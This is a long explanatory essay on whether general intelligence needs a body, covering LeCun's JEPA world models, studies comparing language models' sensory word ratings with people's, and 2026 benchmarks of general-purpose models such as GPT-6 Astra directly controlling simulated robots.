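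So people can become generally intelligent with very little ability to walk or handle things, but this doesn't show that they could do it by watching alone. A child who can't crawl still chooses where to look, cries and sees who comes, and asks people to fetch things. She also has a brain that evolved in animals that moved. The evidence therefore leaves open whether a learner needs some control over what happens next.

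### How a joint-embedding predictive architecture works

In his lecture at Brown University, LeCun defined a world model as one that predicts the result of an imagined action, so intervention is part of the definition. He told Gamble, whose firm has invested in AMI Labs, that he spent about ten years failing to build one because he was trying to predict every pixel of a video. A pen balanced upright on someone's hand will certainly fall when they let go, but nobody can say in which direction. A network that has to predict the exact picture wastes effort on details that cannot be predicted.

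His alternative, which he proposed in 2022, is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It predicts a list of numbers that summarises the scene, called a representation or embedding, instead of the picture itself. The best-documented example is V-JEPA 2, which LeCun and others built at Meta before he left. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe the training:

1. A program cuts a video clip into small blocks and removes some of them.
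2. A network called the encoder turns the remaining blocks, $x$, into vectors.
3. A second network, the predictor, receives these vectors and the positions of the missing blocks, and estimates the vectors for what is missing.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the complete clip, $y$, to produce the correct vectors.
5. Training adjusts the encoder and predictor to reduce the difference.

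The quantity that training drives down is

$$\big\| P(\Delta, E(x)) - \text{sg}(\bar{E}(y)) \big\|_1$$

where $E$ is the encoder, $\bar{E}$ its copy, $P$ the predictor and $\Delta$ the positions of the missing blocks. The double bars add up the sizes of all the differences, counting only the missing blocks.

If the encoder turned every clip into the same vector, the predictor could always output that vector and make no errors, although neither network would have learned anything. V-JEPA 2 has two safeguards against this failure, which researchers call collapse. The "sg" in the formula stands for stop-gradient, which means that training treats the correct vectors as fixed and cannot change them to make the prediction easier. The copy's weights are also a running average of the encoder's past weights, so the correct vectors change only gradually.

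Newer versions prevent collapse more directly. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) uses a design called LeWM, which adds a penalty to the prediction error:

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \, \mathcal{R}(E)$$

The penalty $\mathcal{R}$, called SIGReg, is small when the vectors for different scenes spread out evenly in all directions, like a round cloud of points, and large when they bunch together. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. A collapsed encoder would give every scene the same vector, so the penalty would be high even though the prediction error was zero.

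### From watching to acting

After training on video, V-JEPA 2 could fill in missing parts of a clip, but it could not take account of what an agent might do. Assran and colleagues noted this limitation and added a second training stage to fix it. They left the encoder unchanged and trained a new predictor on robot recordings. It learned to predict the vectors of the next frame, a quarter of a second later, from the current frame's vectors, the position of the robot's gripper and the action the robot took.

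This predictor allows the robot to plan by search. Somebody supplies a photograph of the goal, such as a cup standing on a plate, and the encoder turns it into vectors $z_g$. The program then looks for the actions $a$ that minimise

$$\big\| P(a; s, z) - z_g \big\|_1$$

where $s$ is the gripper's present state and $z$ the encoded view from the camera. It starts with 800 random actions, predicts the result of each and keeps those that would bring the scene closest to the goal. It then tries 800 more that resemble the best ones, and so on for ten rounds. The robot carries out the winning action, takes a new picture and starts again. Searching through imagined results in this way is what LeCun means by reasoning.

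V-JEPA 2 takes 16 seconds to plan each action on one graphics card. Assran and colleagues also tried Cosmos, a video-generating model from Nvidia, which took four minutes. V-JEPA 2 was also testing ten times as many actions, so it took about 2 milliseconds per imagined action, compared with 300 for Cosmos, a 150-fold difference. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of world models, describes V-JEPA 2's advantage as 15-fold under comparable conditions, which doesn't account for the number of actions tested.

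### What V-JEPA 2 could do

Meta's researchers trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. They tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings, and compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action model from 2024. Each figure below is the average of ten attempts in each laboratory:

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
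|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

V-JEPA 2 did better than Octo after training on about 23,000 robot recordings, while Octo had trained on more than a million. Cosmos, which had trained on 20 million hours of video, never managed to pick up an object and place it. This supports LeCun's view that predicting every pixel is a poor way to prepare for action.

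The tests were small, though. With 20 attempts, a success rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 92%. V-JEPA 2 also placed the box more often than it grasped it in the separate grasping test, even though placing a box requires grasping it. For the placing task, the researchers gave the model pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the goal. They also moved the camera by hand until they found a position that worked. Placing one object took about 18 actions, or nearly five minutes of planning. As the model predicts more steps ahead, errors build up and the number of possible plans grows exponentially, so it couldn't plan a whole meal this way.

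V-JEPA 2 also fits poorly with the claim that machines must learn by acting. It did not experiment during training, and learned the effects of actions from recordings of robots that people teleoperated. It trained on more than 16,000 times as much video as robot data. The results suggest that a model needs data showing which action led to which result, but not that it has to choose the actions itself.

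### What LeCun's and Li's groups have done since

AMI Labs has published little that would settle the matter. When it raised its first money in March 2026, its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it would start with fundamental research and was not a company that could release a product in three months, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that it still had no product in early June and employed about a dozen people. The article also describes two papers from LeCun's circle in late May, one offering a formal proof in support of JEPA and the other finding that current world models were brittle.

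*Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) reports that in late October LeCun and Randall Balestriero claimed to have shown that a small, well-trained model represents the world better than a language model 660 times its size. LeCun has a company to promote, but if the claim holds up, it would support choosing data carefully instead of making models bigger. Even so, a model can represent a scene well and still be unable to do much with it, as the network that predicted orbits without using Newton's law showed.

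Other researchers are extending the method. *RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps V-JEPA's encoder and trains the predictor on a much larger collection of demonstrations from several kinds of robot. AMI Labs' case depends on knowledge transferring between bodies, but V-JEPA 2 was trained and tested on the same kind of arm. *LeWAM* (2026) trains one network to predict both the next state and the next action, so it can act immediately or first check several actions it has proposed. In *JEPA-VLA* (2026), V-JEPA 2's vectors gave the positions of a robot arm and nearby objects more precisely than those of two well-known encoders trained on still images. The paper proposes using these vectors inside vision-language-action models, so JEPA may become a component of systems built on language models instead of replacing them.

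World Labs works on a different problem. Fortune's *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026) describes an essay in which Li divides world models into three kinds. Renderers produce convincing pictures, simulators reproduce a world's physical structure, and planners predict what a robot should do. Li thinks renderers are the most commercially successful but cannot be trusted to teach robots much.

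Her company's newest model does some rendering and some simulation. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) presents a model that turns one or more photographs into a scene that a user can view from any angle, for up to a minute of video. The model fills in whatever the photographs don't show, such as the back of a robot or a lawn beside a pool. The company says Atlas outperforms specialised systems at reconstructing places from pictures. Diario TI's *World Labs presenta Atlas, un modelo de IA* points out that World Labs ran these comparisons itself, and that in the camera-control test it gave Atlas the exact camera path while rival models had only a description in words.

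Atlas is of limited use to the argument about causes because moving a camera changes what the viewer sees but not the scene. A model can learn what a cup looks like from behind without learning what happens if someone pushes it. World Labs offers Atlas for building virtual places where robots can practise, and their value will depend on how realistically the objects in them behave. The chipmaker AMD agreed in September to buy World Labs for about $8.2 billion in stock, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion*. The price is evidence that AMD expects demand for such models, not that they lead to general intelligence.

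### Why build a robot in human shape?

LeCun's plans do not require a humanoid robot. He told Gamble that a world model could help control a jet engine, a chemical process or a patient's blood sugar.

Companies that make humanoid robots usually give two reasons for the human shape. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips for robots, gave both at the Computex trade show in 2024. The first is that people built the world to suit their own bodies, so a robot with the same shape can adapt to it most easily. The second is that such a robot moves as people do, so its developers can train it on demonstrations and videos of people, which are far more plentiful than recordings of other robots.

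Wang Xiaogang, chairman of the Chinese company ACE Robotics, plans to use the second advantage. He told Reuters that the industry had accumulated about 100,000 hours of data, "far from enough to train embodied foundation models" (*ACE Robotics chairman says robot brains will have 'ChatGPT moment'*, republished by ARY News, 2026). His company is fitting lightweight sensors to people working on production lines, and he expects to collect tens of millions of hours within two years. His figure of 100,000 hours must leave out some recordings of people, because Gamble reports that Generalist, another robotics company, has trained on about 500,000 hours from people wearing recording devices.

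This plan fits badly with the claim that a machine has to learn by acting. If a humanoid can learn from recordings of people at work, its humanlike body makes watching more useful, because what it sees transfers more easily to its own arms and hands. It would still need practice to learn how its motors and grip differ from a person's, but most of its knowledge would come from experiments that people did, much as V-JEPA 2's did.

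Supporters of humanoids also differ in what they promise. Wang expects a "ChatGPT moment" for robots by the end of 2027, followed by four or five years before they are in broad commercial use. His company plans to put its models into at least 1,000 shops in the coming year. His forecast is about physical work, and it could come true even if the robots never learned any mathematics. Elon Musk has made claims about both general intelligence and the market for Optimus, Tesla's humanoid. In 2022 he wrote on Twitter that Tesla's AI might play a role in artificial general intelligence because it trains against the outside world, especially once Optimus arrived. In 2024 he told shareholders that Optimus could make Tesla worth $25 trillion. Bernt Børnich, who runs the humanoid maker 1X, comes closer to a theory of learning. He said in 2025 that homes offer the variety of data that humanoids need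 to become more intelligent and autonomous.

To support Musk's earlier claim, someone would have to show that experience from robots makes a model better at tasks unrelated to robots, and good sales would not show that.

### Experiments in an imagined world

Developers often hope to avoid the cost of real robots by letting models practise in generated worlds. The risk is that a generated world can reproduce a correlation without the correct cause. In the lamp and fan example, if a video model is trained on long footage of the box in which the fan runs 80% of the time when the lamp is on, an agent that switches on the lamp inside the model will see the fan run 80% of the time, even if the real fan controls the lamp. The result of this experiment reflects only the model's assumptions. A generated world cannot correct a mistaken belief about causes unless its training included the right interventions.

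Video models also tend to make mistakes outside their training data. *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (Kang et al., 2024) trained video generators on simulations of simple balls that rolled and collided. Larger models and more data produced nearly perfect predictions for situations like those in training, but barely improved predictions for unfamiliar speeds and sizes. When the training data left out a range of speeds, the model tended to speed up or slow down a ball moving at a missing speed to match one it had seen in training. JEPA avoids predicting pixels, but V-JEPA 2's sensitivity to the camera's position suggests that it has the same problem.

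The larger objection is that neither programme has produced anything as broad as a language model. Reuters reported in August 2026 that AI models able to do a wide range of tasks smoothly in unfamiliar places "remain distant", and the most V-JEPA 2 has done is move cups and boxes. Defenders can fairly answer that language models also began with modest results, and that nobody has yet trained a world model on nearly as much experience of acting as there is text. LeCun himself expects progress to take years.

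Language models are harder to fit into the theory. They became broadly capable at work on a screen by learning first from what people had recorded, which should not be enough if the strongest form of the argument is right. But they also improved a great deal when developers began to train them by trial and error. That improvement is some of the best evidence for learning by acting, and it came from systems without bodies.

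## What text leaves out and what images restore

Researchers can test what a model without senses lacks by giving it and a group of people the same questions about ordinary words. For example, they can ask how pleasant "flower" is, and how strongly people experience a flower by smelling it or by moving their hands. If text leaves out what the senses provide, the model's answers should match people's on pleasantness but differ on smell and movement.

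### Thousands of words, rated by people and models

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' answers to such questions with two existing sets of human ratings. The Glasgow Norms, from 829 people, cover qualities that belong to no particular sense, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word is and how easily it brings a picture to mind. The Lancaster Norms, from 3,500 people, cover six senses, including interoception (the sense of the body's internal state), and movements of five parts of the body. The comparison used 5,553 words for the first set and 4,442 for the second. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images.

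OpenAI's models kept answering that they had no body when asked how much they experienced a word through the senses, so Xu and colleagues asked how much *human beings* experience it that way. The test therefore measures what a model knows about human experience, and a perfect score would not show that the model has any experience of its own.

The main measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two raters place the same words. If no two words tie, it is

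$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of words and $d_i$ is the difference between the two positions of word $i$. If a model ranks five words as people do but swaps the top two, the squared differences add up to 2 and $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. A random order gives about zero.

GPT-3.5, trained only on text, gave ratings that correlated with people's average ratings at 0.90 for pleasantness and 0.71 for concreteness. GPT-4's correlations were 0.93 for both, but only 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm movements.

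Xu and colleagues also checked whether a model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with each other. The table counts the qualities on which they found no evidence that the model did worse:

| Model | Training | Non-sensory (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
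| Gemini | text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

This standard is lenient because one person's ratings are erratic, so a model that gives the typical opinion can agree with each person better than people agree with each other. GPT-4 did so for sight, touch and hand movements, which makes the zeros for the text-only models more striking.

Movement was not always the models' weakest area. Another analysis compared which words each rater treated as similar, taking all the senses together or all the movements together. (Pasta is closer to noodles than to roses, although pasta and roses both smell.) OpenAI's models agreed with people about 0.02 less on the senses than on the non-sensory qualities, and about 0.21 less on movement. Google's models agreed over 0.2 less on both, with no significant difference between the senses and movement.

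### Did images make the difference?

GPT-4 was a newer and generally better model than GPT-3.5, so its higher scores might have had nothing to do with images. Xu and colleagues reasoned that if images were responsible, the improvement should be largest for the qualities most closely related to sight. In the human ratings, how strongly people experience something by seeing it has a correlation of 0.69 with how easily the word for it brings a picture to mind, but only 0.01 with how strongly they experience it by taste. A quality's correlation with sight accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

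This check is sensible, but it covers only 18 qualities and two pairs of models whose makers disclosed little about their training. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) accept the result as evidence that visual input enriches what a model learns from language, and suggest similar tests for sound and smell.

Newer models make the role of images look smaller. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 scales from an earlier study of people. Five of the scales concern the senses and one concerns "self-motion". Here are eight of the models, with their correlations with human ratings:

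| Model | Takes in | Senses | Self-motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | text and images | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | text and images | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 3 8B | text | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | text | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | text | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 12B | text and images | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 3-VL 8B | text and images | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | text | −0.16 | 0.53 |

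Qwen 3 8B, which was trained without images, came close to the leading multimodal models on the senses, which shows that a model can learn from text to rate sensory experience much as people do. Qwen 3-VL 8B, the version with vision, did far worse, but the two also differ in other parts of their training, so the gap doesn't show that images do harm. Size seems to matter more than images, at least for Llama, whose score rose from −0.16 to 0.73 as the model got larger, without any images.

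The self-motion scores are harder to interpret. The six models with the best overall results scored 0.84 to 0.89 on the senses but only 0.12 to 0.58 on self-motion, which looks like the weakness that Xu's team found. But only one question measures self-motion, and the small Gemma 3 12B scored 0.69 on it while Google's much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.12. I doubt that Gemini has less information about what moves. Its low score may come from a different reading of the question.

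Low scores may also reflect how a model uses a rating scale. GPT-4o-mini accepts images, yet its ratings of how strongly people experience things by sight correlated at −0.08 with human ratings. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained it further on human ratings. Its agreement with people about which words have similar associations with the senses and movement rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training only on Dutch sensory ratings also raised its agreement about movement in English, from 0.11 to 0.35. The model gained no new senses, so it either already had much of the information or learned it from the ratings, which came from people with bodies. The improvement was narrow, though, since training on similar material in a question-and-answer format barely improved its ratings.

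Models differ from people much more when they aren't told what to rate. In another of Chlapanis's experiments, models listed four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "hug, friends, joy, sun" for "sympathy", the example in the instructions. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people do. The highest correlation between a model and people was about 0.37, whereas two groups of people would reach about 0.97. Larger models did no better.

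A lack of senses is a doubtful explanation for this. It should matter most for concrete words such as "dog", but in a second experiment models matched people better on concrete words (up to 0.53) than on abstract ones (up to 0.36). The results show that models do not describe concepts as people do, but that may have as much to do with how developers train them to answer as with their lack of senses.

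### What blind people know about colours and animals

People born blind offer a different comparison, since they lack sight but learn as other people do. The neuroscientist Marina Bedny and her colleagues have studied what people born blind know about how things look.

Colour is the clearest case because only sight detects it. Many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green, according to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts. In 2021, Bedny's group reported that blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups judged that two bananas were more likely to share a colour than two cars were, and gave similar reasons. Their judgements about invented objects were also similar. The blind participants had missed some facts about colour but understood why things have the colours they do.

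Bedny's group had earlier asked blind and sighted people to sort and order animals by appearance. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* recounts that both groups ranked elephants and rhinos as larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people ranked bears as larger than cows. The groups disagreed most about colour, although sighted people found it the easiest feature to put into words. If blind people learned mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have known colour best. They seemed instead to work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived.

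Later studies also found the largest differences for animals. Blind and sighted people differ more over how similar a crow is to a dove than over how similar a swamp is to a bay, according to *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people listed fewer perceptual features of animals than sighted people did, but the two groups had much of their knowledge in common.

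These studies show that people can learn a great deal about a sense they lack by talking to others and drawing inferences. They also show that a few wrong answers about appearance don't prove a lack of understanding. But they cannot show that a system with no senses could learn in the same way. Blind people can learn size and shape by touch, as *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* points out, and even their understanding of colour may draw on experience of other properties that vary between objects, such as texture.

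### Do images improve a model's language?

Children learn to talk from far less language than a language model trains on, perhaps because they can see what people are talking about. In the BabyLM challenge, researchers can test this idea with models trained on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear while growing up.

One entry, *Acquiring Linguistic Knowledge from Multimodal Input* (2024), trained models on different amounts of text and images. Earlier multimodal models had sometimes become worse at language, possibly because simple captions made them forget more complex sentences, so these models kept training on ordinary text throughout. In a small number of runs, the images did no harm but brought no consistent benefit. The 2024 challenge had a separate track for models trained on text and captioned images, and no entry beat the organisers' baseline models. These null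 results may be due more to the training methods than to the images.

In a much larger test, described in *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and others on the same amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens of other material, such as video and captioned pictures. They measured language ability by perplexity, which is $e^{L/N}$, where $L$ is the sum that pre-training drives down and $N$ is the number of tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if choosing between ten equally likely tokens.

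On ordinary web text, the model also trained on video did slightly better than the text-only model, and the one also trained on captioned pictures did slightly worse. On a less familiar collection of notes, every model with visual training did slightly worse than the text-only model. Tong and colleagues suspect that the captions, which differ from ordinary writing, are a more likely cause of the worse results than the pictures.

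Combining text and visual data mostly improved visual tasks rather than language. Adding text to a fixed amount of visual data made models better at generating images. Models also answered questions about pictures better after training on 20 billion tokens of such questions plus 80 billion tokens of text, video or captioned pictures than after training on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone.

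Doubling the training data by adding visual data did almost nothing to improve the model's language, even though the paper, which LeCun co-wrote, compares text in its introduction to the shadows in Plato's cave. The result fits Chalmers's expectation that models trained with and without images would do about equally well on written tasks. The test is not decisive, because predicting web text seldom depends on knowing how objects behave, and the models were small, with 1.5 billion parameters active at a time. Written questions about unfamiliar physical situations would be a better test.

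### How text helps a model to see

In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) investigated which kinds of training text help a language model that later receives images. They trained language models on different mixtures of text, connected each to an image encoder, and trained the combined model on a million captioned pictures and 3.5 million instructions. Most of the language models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 30 billion tokens of text.

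Text describing how things look helped, but a small amount was enough. Code, mathematics and science helped more, and their benefit kept growing until they made up about 75% of the text. In a finer search, the best mixture contained about 60% reasoning material and 15% visual description. The model trained on it scored 32.7% on a set of visual tests, compared with 30.7% for the worst mixture. Han and colleagues used the same random seed throughout, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

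They also found signs that perception and reasoning are separate abilities. Models that were good at recognising things also tended to be good at reading text in images, but were not reliably better at visual puzzles or science questions. Removing the training examples that taught perception hurt recognition and reading most. Adding more reasoning text improved performance on reasoning-heavy visual tasks with all three image encoders they tried. A model can therefore learn much of how to reason about pictures before it has seen any, but learning to recognise what is in them depends more on visual training.

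### Finding the way around a room

Some of the clearest failures of multimodal models have been in spatial reasoning. *Thinking in Space* (Yang et al., 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, a set of more than 5,000 questions about videos filmed while walking through rooms. A typical question is whether the stove would be to your left or right if you stood by the fridge facing the washing machine. People averaged 79%, while the best model at launch, Gemini 1.5 Pro, averaged about 45%.

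*BabyVision* (January 2026) tests more basic skills, such as following one line through a tangle or spotting a slightly different shape. These tasks are hard to solve by describing the picture in words. At launch, adults averaged 94.1% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.7%, below six-year-old children.

Both scores come from models that their makers have since replaced, and the leading models' rise on ARC-AGI-3 within six months shows how quickly such scores can become outdated. Still, the two scores show that by the start of 2026, training on huge numbers of images had not given models the visual skills of a young child.

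A wrong answer about the stove could have several causes. The model may have failed to recognise the stove, forgotten where it was by the end of the video, or remembered the layout and made a mistake in turning it around. Written coordinates would remove the need for sight and for remembering the video. Put the fridge at (0, 0), the washing machine at (0, 3) and the stove at (−2, 1). If $f$ is the direction you face and $s$ the direction of the stove, then

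$$f_x s_y - f_y s_x = (0)(1) - (3)(-2) = 6$$

A positive result means that the stove is on your left. A study could give a model the same question in three forms:

| What the model receives | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Written coordinates | spatial reasoning |
| One picture showing the whole room | reasoning and perception |
| A video that shows the objects at different times | reasoning, perception and memory |

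If the model succeeds with the coordinates but fails with the picture, the problem is probably perception. If it fails only with the video, it probably has trouble remembering the room or combining the separate views.

Yang and colleagues used a less direct method, reading the model's explanations of its wrong answers, and attributed about 70% of the errors to spatial reasoning. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. They also had models draw a map of the room before answering, which improved judgements of distance. The maps were fairly accurate for objects close together and worse for those far apart. Asking the models to reason step by step in words did not help overall. These results suggest that the models have trouble combining views into one layout, which a model might overcome by keeping a map or writing code.

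### Weight, grip and the feel of movement

Video can teach a model how a scene changes as the viewer moves. Tong and colleagues trained models to predict what a robot's camera would see after a given movement. Adding 50 billion tokens of ordinary video to 50 billion tokens of robot navigation worked better than doubling the navigation data. In another test, with 200 billion tokens, performance levelled off once navigation data made up about 1% of the total. The model needed some examples that linked movements to views, but it learned most of the rest from video.

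Force is harder to learn by watching. Suppose a robot lifts a steel flask between two fingers. To stop it slipping, each finger must press with a force $N$ of at least

$$N = \frac{mg}{2\mu}$$

where $m$ is the flask's mass, $g$ is 9.8 m/s² and $\mu$ describes how well the fingers grip the steel. If $\mu$ is 0.5, an empty flask of 0.3 kg needs about 2.9 newtons and a full one of 0.8 kg needs about 7.8. If the steel is wet and $\mu$ falls to 0.2, the full flask needs nearly 20. A model can learn this formula and the usual weight of a flask from text, but the full and empty flasks look the same. As with the jar that might be full or empty, a robot has to handle the flask to find out, by watching for slips or using touch sensors in its fingers.

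Ordinary video also leaves out the sense that lets people know where their arms are when their eyes are closed, but robot recordings usually include joint positions.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the models rate movement poorly either because people seldom describe their movements in detail or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. Wu's results support the first explanation, since a model improved after training only on ratings. But knowing that people strongly associate "kick" with the foot is different from being able to kick a ball. Researchers could test that ability with a robot, but not with word ratings.

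## General-purpose models controlling robots directly

In 2026, several research groups tested whether general-purpose models could apply their knowledge of movement by connecting them to robots and letting them choose the movements. In July, the best model completed about one in eighteen simulated kitchen tasks. By September, in a different simulated test, GPT-6 Astra had outscored 40 policies trained on robot data, but it failed 96% of the time on tasks that demanded precision.

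### One episode, step by step

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, describe an episode in which Astra had to pick up a pair of scissors with a simulated two-armed robot and lift them at least 10 cm. The harness repeats these steps until the model succeeds, gives up or runs out of turns:

1. The harness sends the model three colour pictures, one from the robot's head camera and one from each wrist. It adds the position of both grippers and the angle of every joint.
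2. The model replies with a target for one or both grippers: a position in metres, three angles and how far to open. It attaches a short note giving its reasons.
3. Conventional software checks the target, calculates which joint angles would put the gripper there and plans a path.
4. The robot moves.
5. The harness sends new pictures and reports how far from the target the gripper ended up.

The calculation in step 3 is called inverse kinematics, and it needs only geometry. Take a flat arm with its shoulder at (0, 0) and two links of lengths $l_1$ and $l_2$. To put the gripper at $(x, y)$, the elbow has to bend by an angle $\theta$ such that

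$$\cos\theta = \frac{x^2 + y^2 - l_1^2 - l_2^2}{2\,l_1 l_2}$$

If both links are 0.3 m long and the target is at (0.3, 0.3), the right-hand side is zero and the elbow bends by 90 degrees. If the target is 0.7 m away, the right-hand side is about 1.7. No angle has a cosine above 1, so the software reports to the model that the arm cannot reach the target. Real arms have six or seven joints, which makes the calculation longer, but it still involves no learning.

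Zhang and colleagues made the scissors episode harder by reversing the sign of every position coordinate. They did not explain the change, although the limits in the tool's description gave a clue. On its fourth turn, Astra located the scissors ahead of the gripper and tried to move towards them, but the wrist camera then showed the near edge of the table. Astra identified that it had confused forward and back and entered a target back across the table, which the software rejected as unreachable. By the twelfth turn, the gripper was almost above the hinge of the scissors. On the seventeenth, Astra detected that the gripper had not closed completely, which suggested that it was holding something, and raised it a few millimetres to check. Two turns later, it lifted the scissors, completing the task.

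This episode is one of the better ones. Astra had solved all eight scenes under normal conditions. It succeeded in four of them with reversed coordinates, in all eight when the researchers turned the pictures upside down, and in three when they knocked every movement off target by about 10 cm. Eight attempts are too few for a reliable success rate, but the episode shows a model using the result of one movement to correct the next.

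### What earlier systems left to other software

Language models had helped control robots for years without choosing the movements. In SayCan, the model only planned the steps. In Code as Policies, a 2022 system, the model wrote a program before the robot started, which then controlled the robot by fixed rules. If the robot met a situation the program did not cover, the model could not intervene.

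Zhang and colleagues cite an early experiment in which GPT-4 came close to controlling a robot directly. The model generated paths for a gripper but relied on separate vision models to find the objects.

Even in direct control, the model chooses only where the gripper should go, and conventional software plans the path and moves the joints. Whether this counts as controlling a body depends partly on the definition, but people don't consciously choose the angle of each joint either.

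### Anthropic's tests in July

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, tested twelve models from several companies. In one part, each model controlled a simulated arm on 40 tasks adapted from the LIBERO benchmark, such as putting a plate on a stove, with five attempts at each. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did best. Newer models usually got further before they failed, and were more likely to reach and grasp the right object.

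Humanoids were harder to control. In simulation, no model got the Unitree G1, which has 29 joints, to stand up from a collapsed position, even by writing a control program. A few newer models kept it balanced for longer when it was already upright.

The models had an advantage in these tests because the researchers paused the simulation of legged robots while a model generated its next command. A real robot would keep falling. Berman and colleagues estimate that a real legged robot would need about 83 commands per second. The models produced 0.2 to 0.4 even without reasoning first, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. This figure doesn't apply to an arm bolted to a table, which can hold still while it waits for a command.

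Zhang and colleagues later recorded Astra making a humanoid walk, sit down and pick something up. But Astra's commands included "walk" and "turn", and the recordings don't show what software converted these into steps, so they aren't evidence that Astra could keep a humanoid balanced.

### GPT-6 Astra against 40 robot policies

In their main test, Zhang and colleagues gave Astra 50 attempts at each of the 42 simulated tasks in the RoboDojo benchmark and compared its results with those of 40 policies on the public leaderboard. Astra had the highest average success rate, 22.48%, followed by DM0.5 with 19.34%.

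The average conceals large differences between types of task:

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | Best policy for this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% | 17.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% | 4.4% |

Astra did best on tasks where the hard part was understanding what to do. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at stacking blocks in an order described in words, compared with 2.7% for the best robot policy. But it never inserted tubes into a rack, which one policy did in 59.3% of attempts, or completed a game of noughts and crosses, which another policy did in 58.7%. Astra knows the rules of noughts and crosses, so it must have failed at a physical step, such as placing the pieces.

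Astra's first place depends on how the benchmark weights the different types of task. Without the open-ended tasks, DM0.5 leads Astra by 23.7% to 20.4%. The result is therefore good evidence that a general-purpose model can compete with dedicated ones, but not that Astra is a better robot controller overall.

Astra's prompt also included a "task recipe" from the benchmark's wiki, which the 40 rival policies didn't have. The recipe described the task and the stages that earned points, but not the movements. Nobody reran the 40 policies with it. The recipe can't explain most of Astra's score, because OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 received the same kind of recipe through the same harness and succeeded only 0.88% of the time. DeepSeek-Flash, with fewer attempts, reached 1.92%. But Astra may have been better at using the recipe, and the study doesn't include a run without it.

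### Other benchmarks show a similar split

*Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison, giving Astra and the robot policies the same camera views and readings from the robot. Over 510 simulated episodes of 26 tasks, Astra's average success rate was 46.7%, third among nine systems. The leader, OpenWAM-α, had 55.3%. Astra's success rate was 73.2% on short tasks, 27.3% on long ones, and 11.3% on those that needed high precision.

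Astra received a description of one successful demonstration of each task, so this was not a zero-shot test. The policies had a larger advantage, since their training included demonstrations from the benchmark itself (6,600 for π0.5, a well-known vision-language-action model). A demonstration does not always help a general-purpose model. When Zhang and colleagues added one to Astra's prompt, its success rate on a matched set of attempts fell from 22.9% to 17.9% if the demonstration was shown in pictures and to 12.9% if it was described in words. They suspect that Astra sometimes copied positions from the demonstration that were wrong for the new scene.

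Astra's second-place result on RoboDojo's memory tasks may be due more to the harness than to the model, since the harness deleted all pictures older than two turns. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 737 of 800 episodes (92.1%) on a benchmark of robot memory. The best policy on the leaderboard scored 60.8%.

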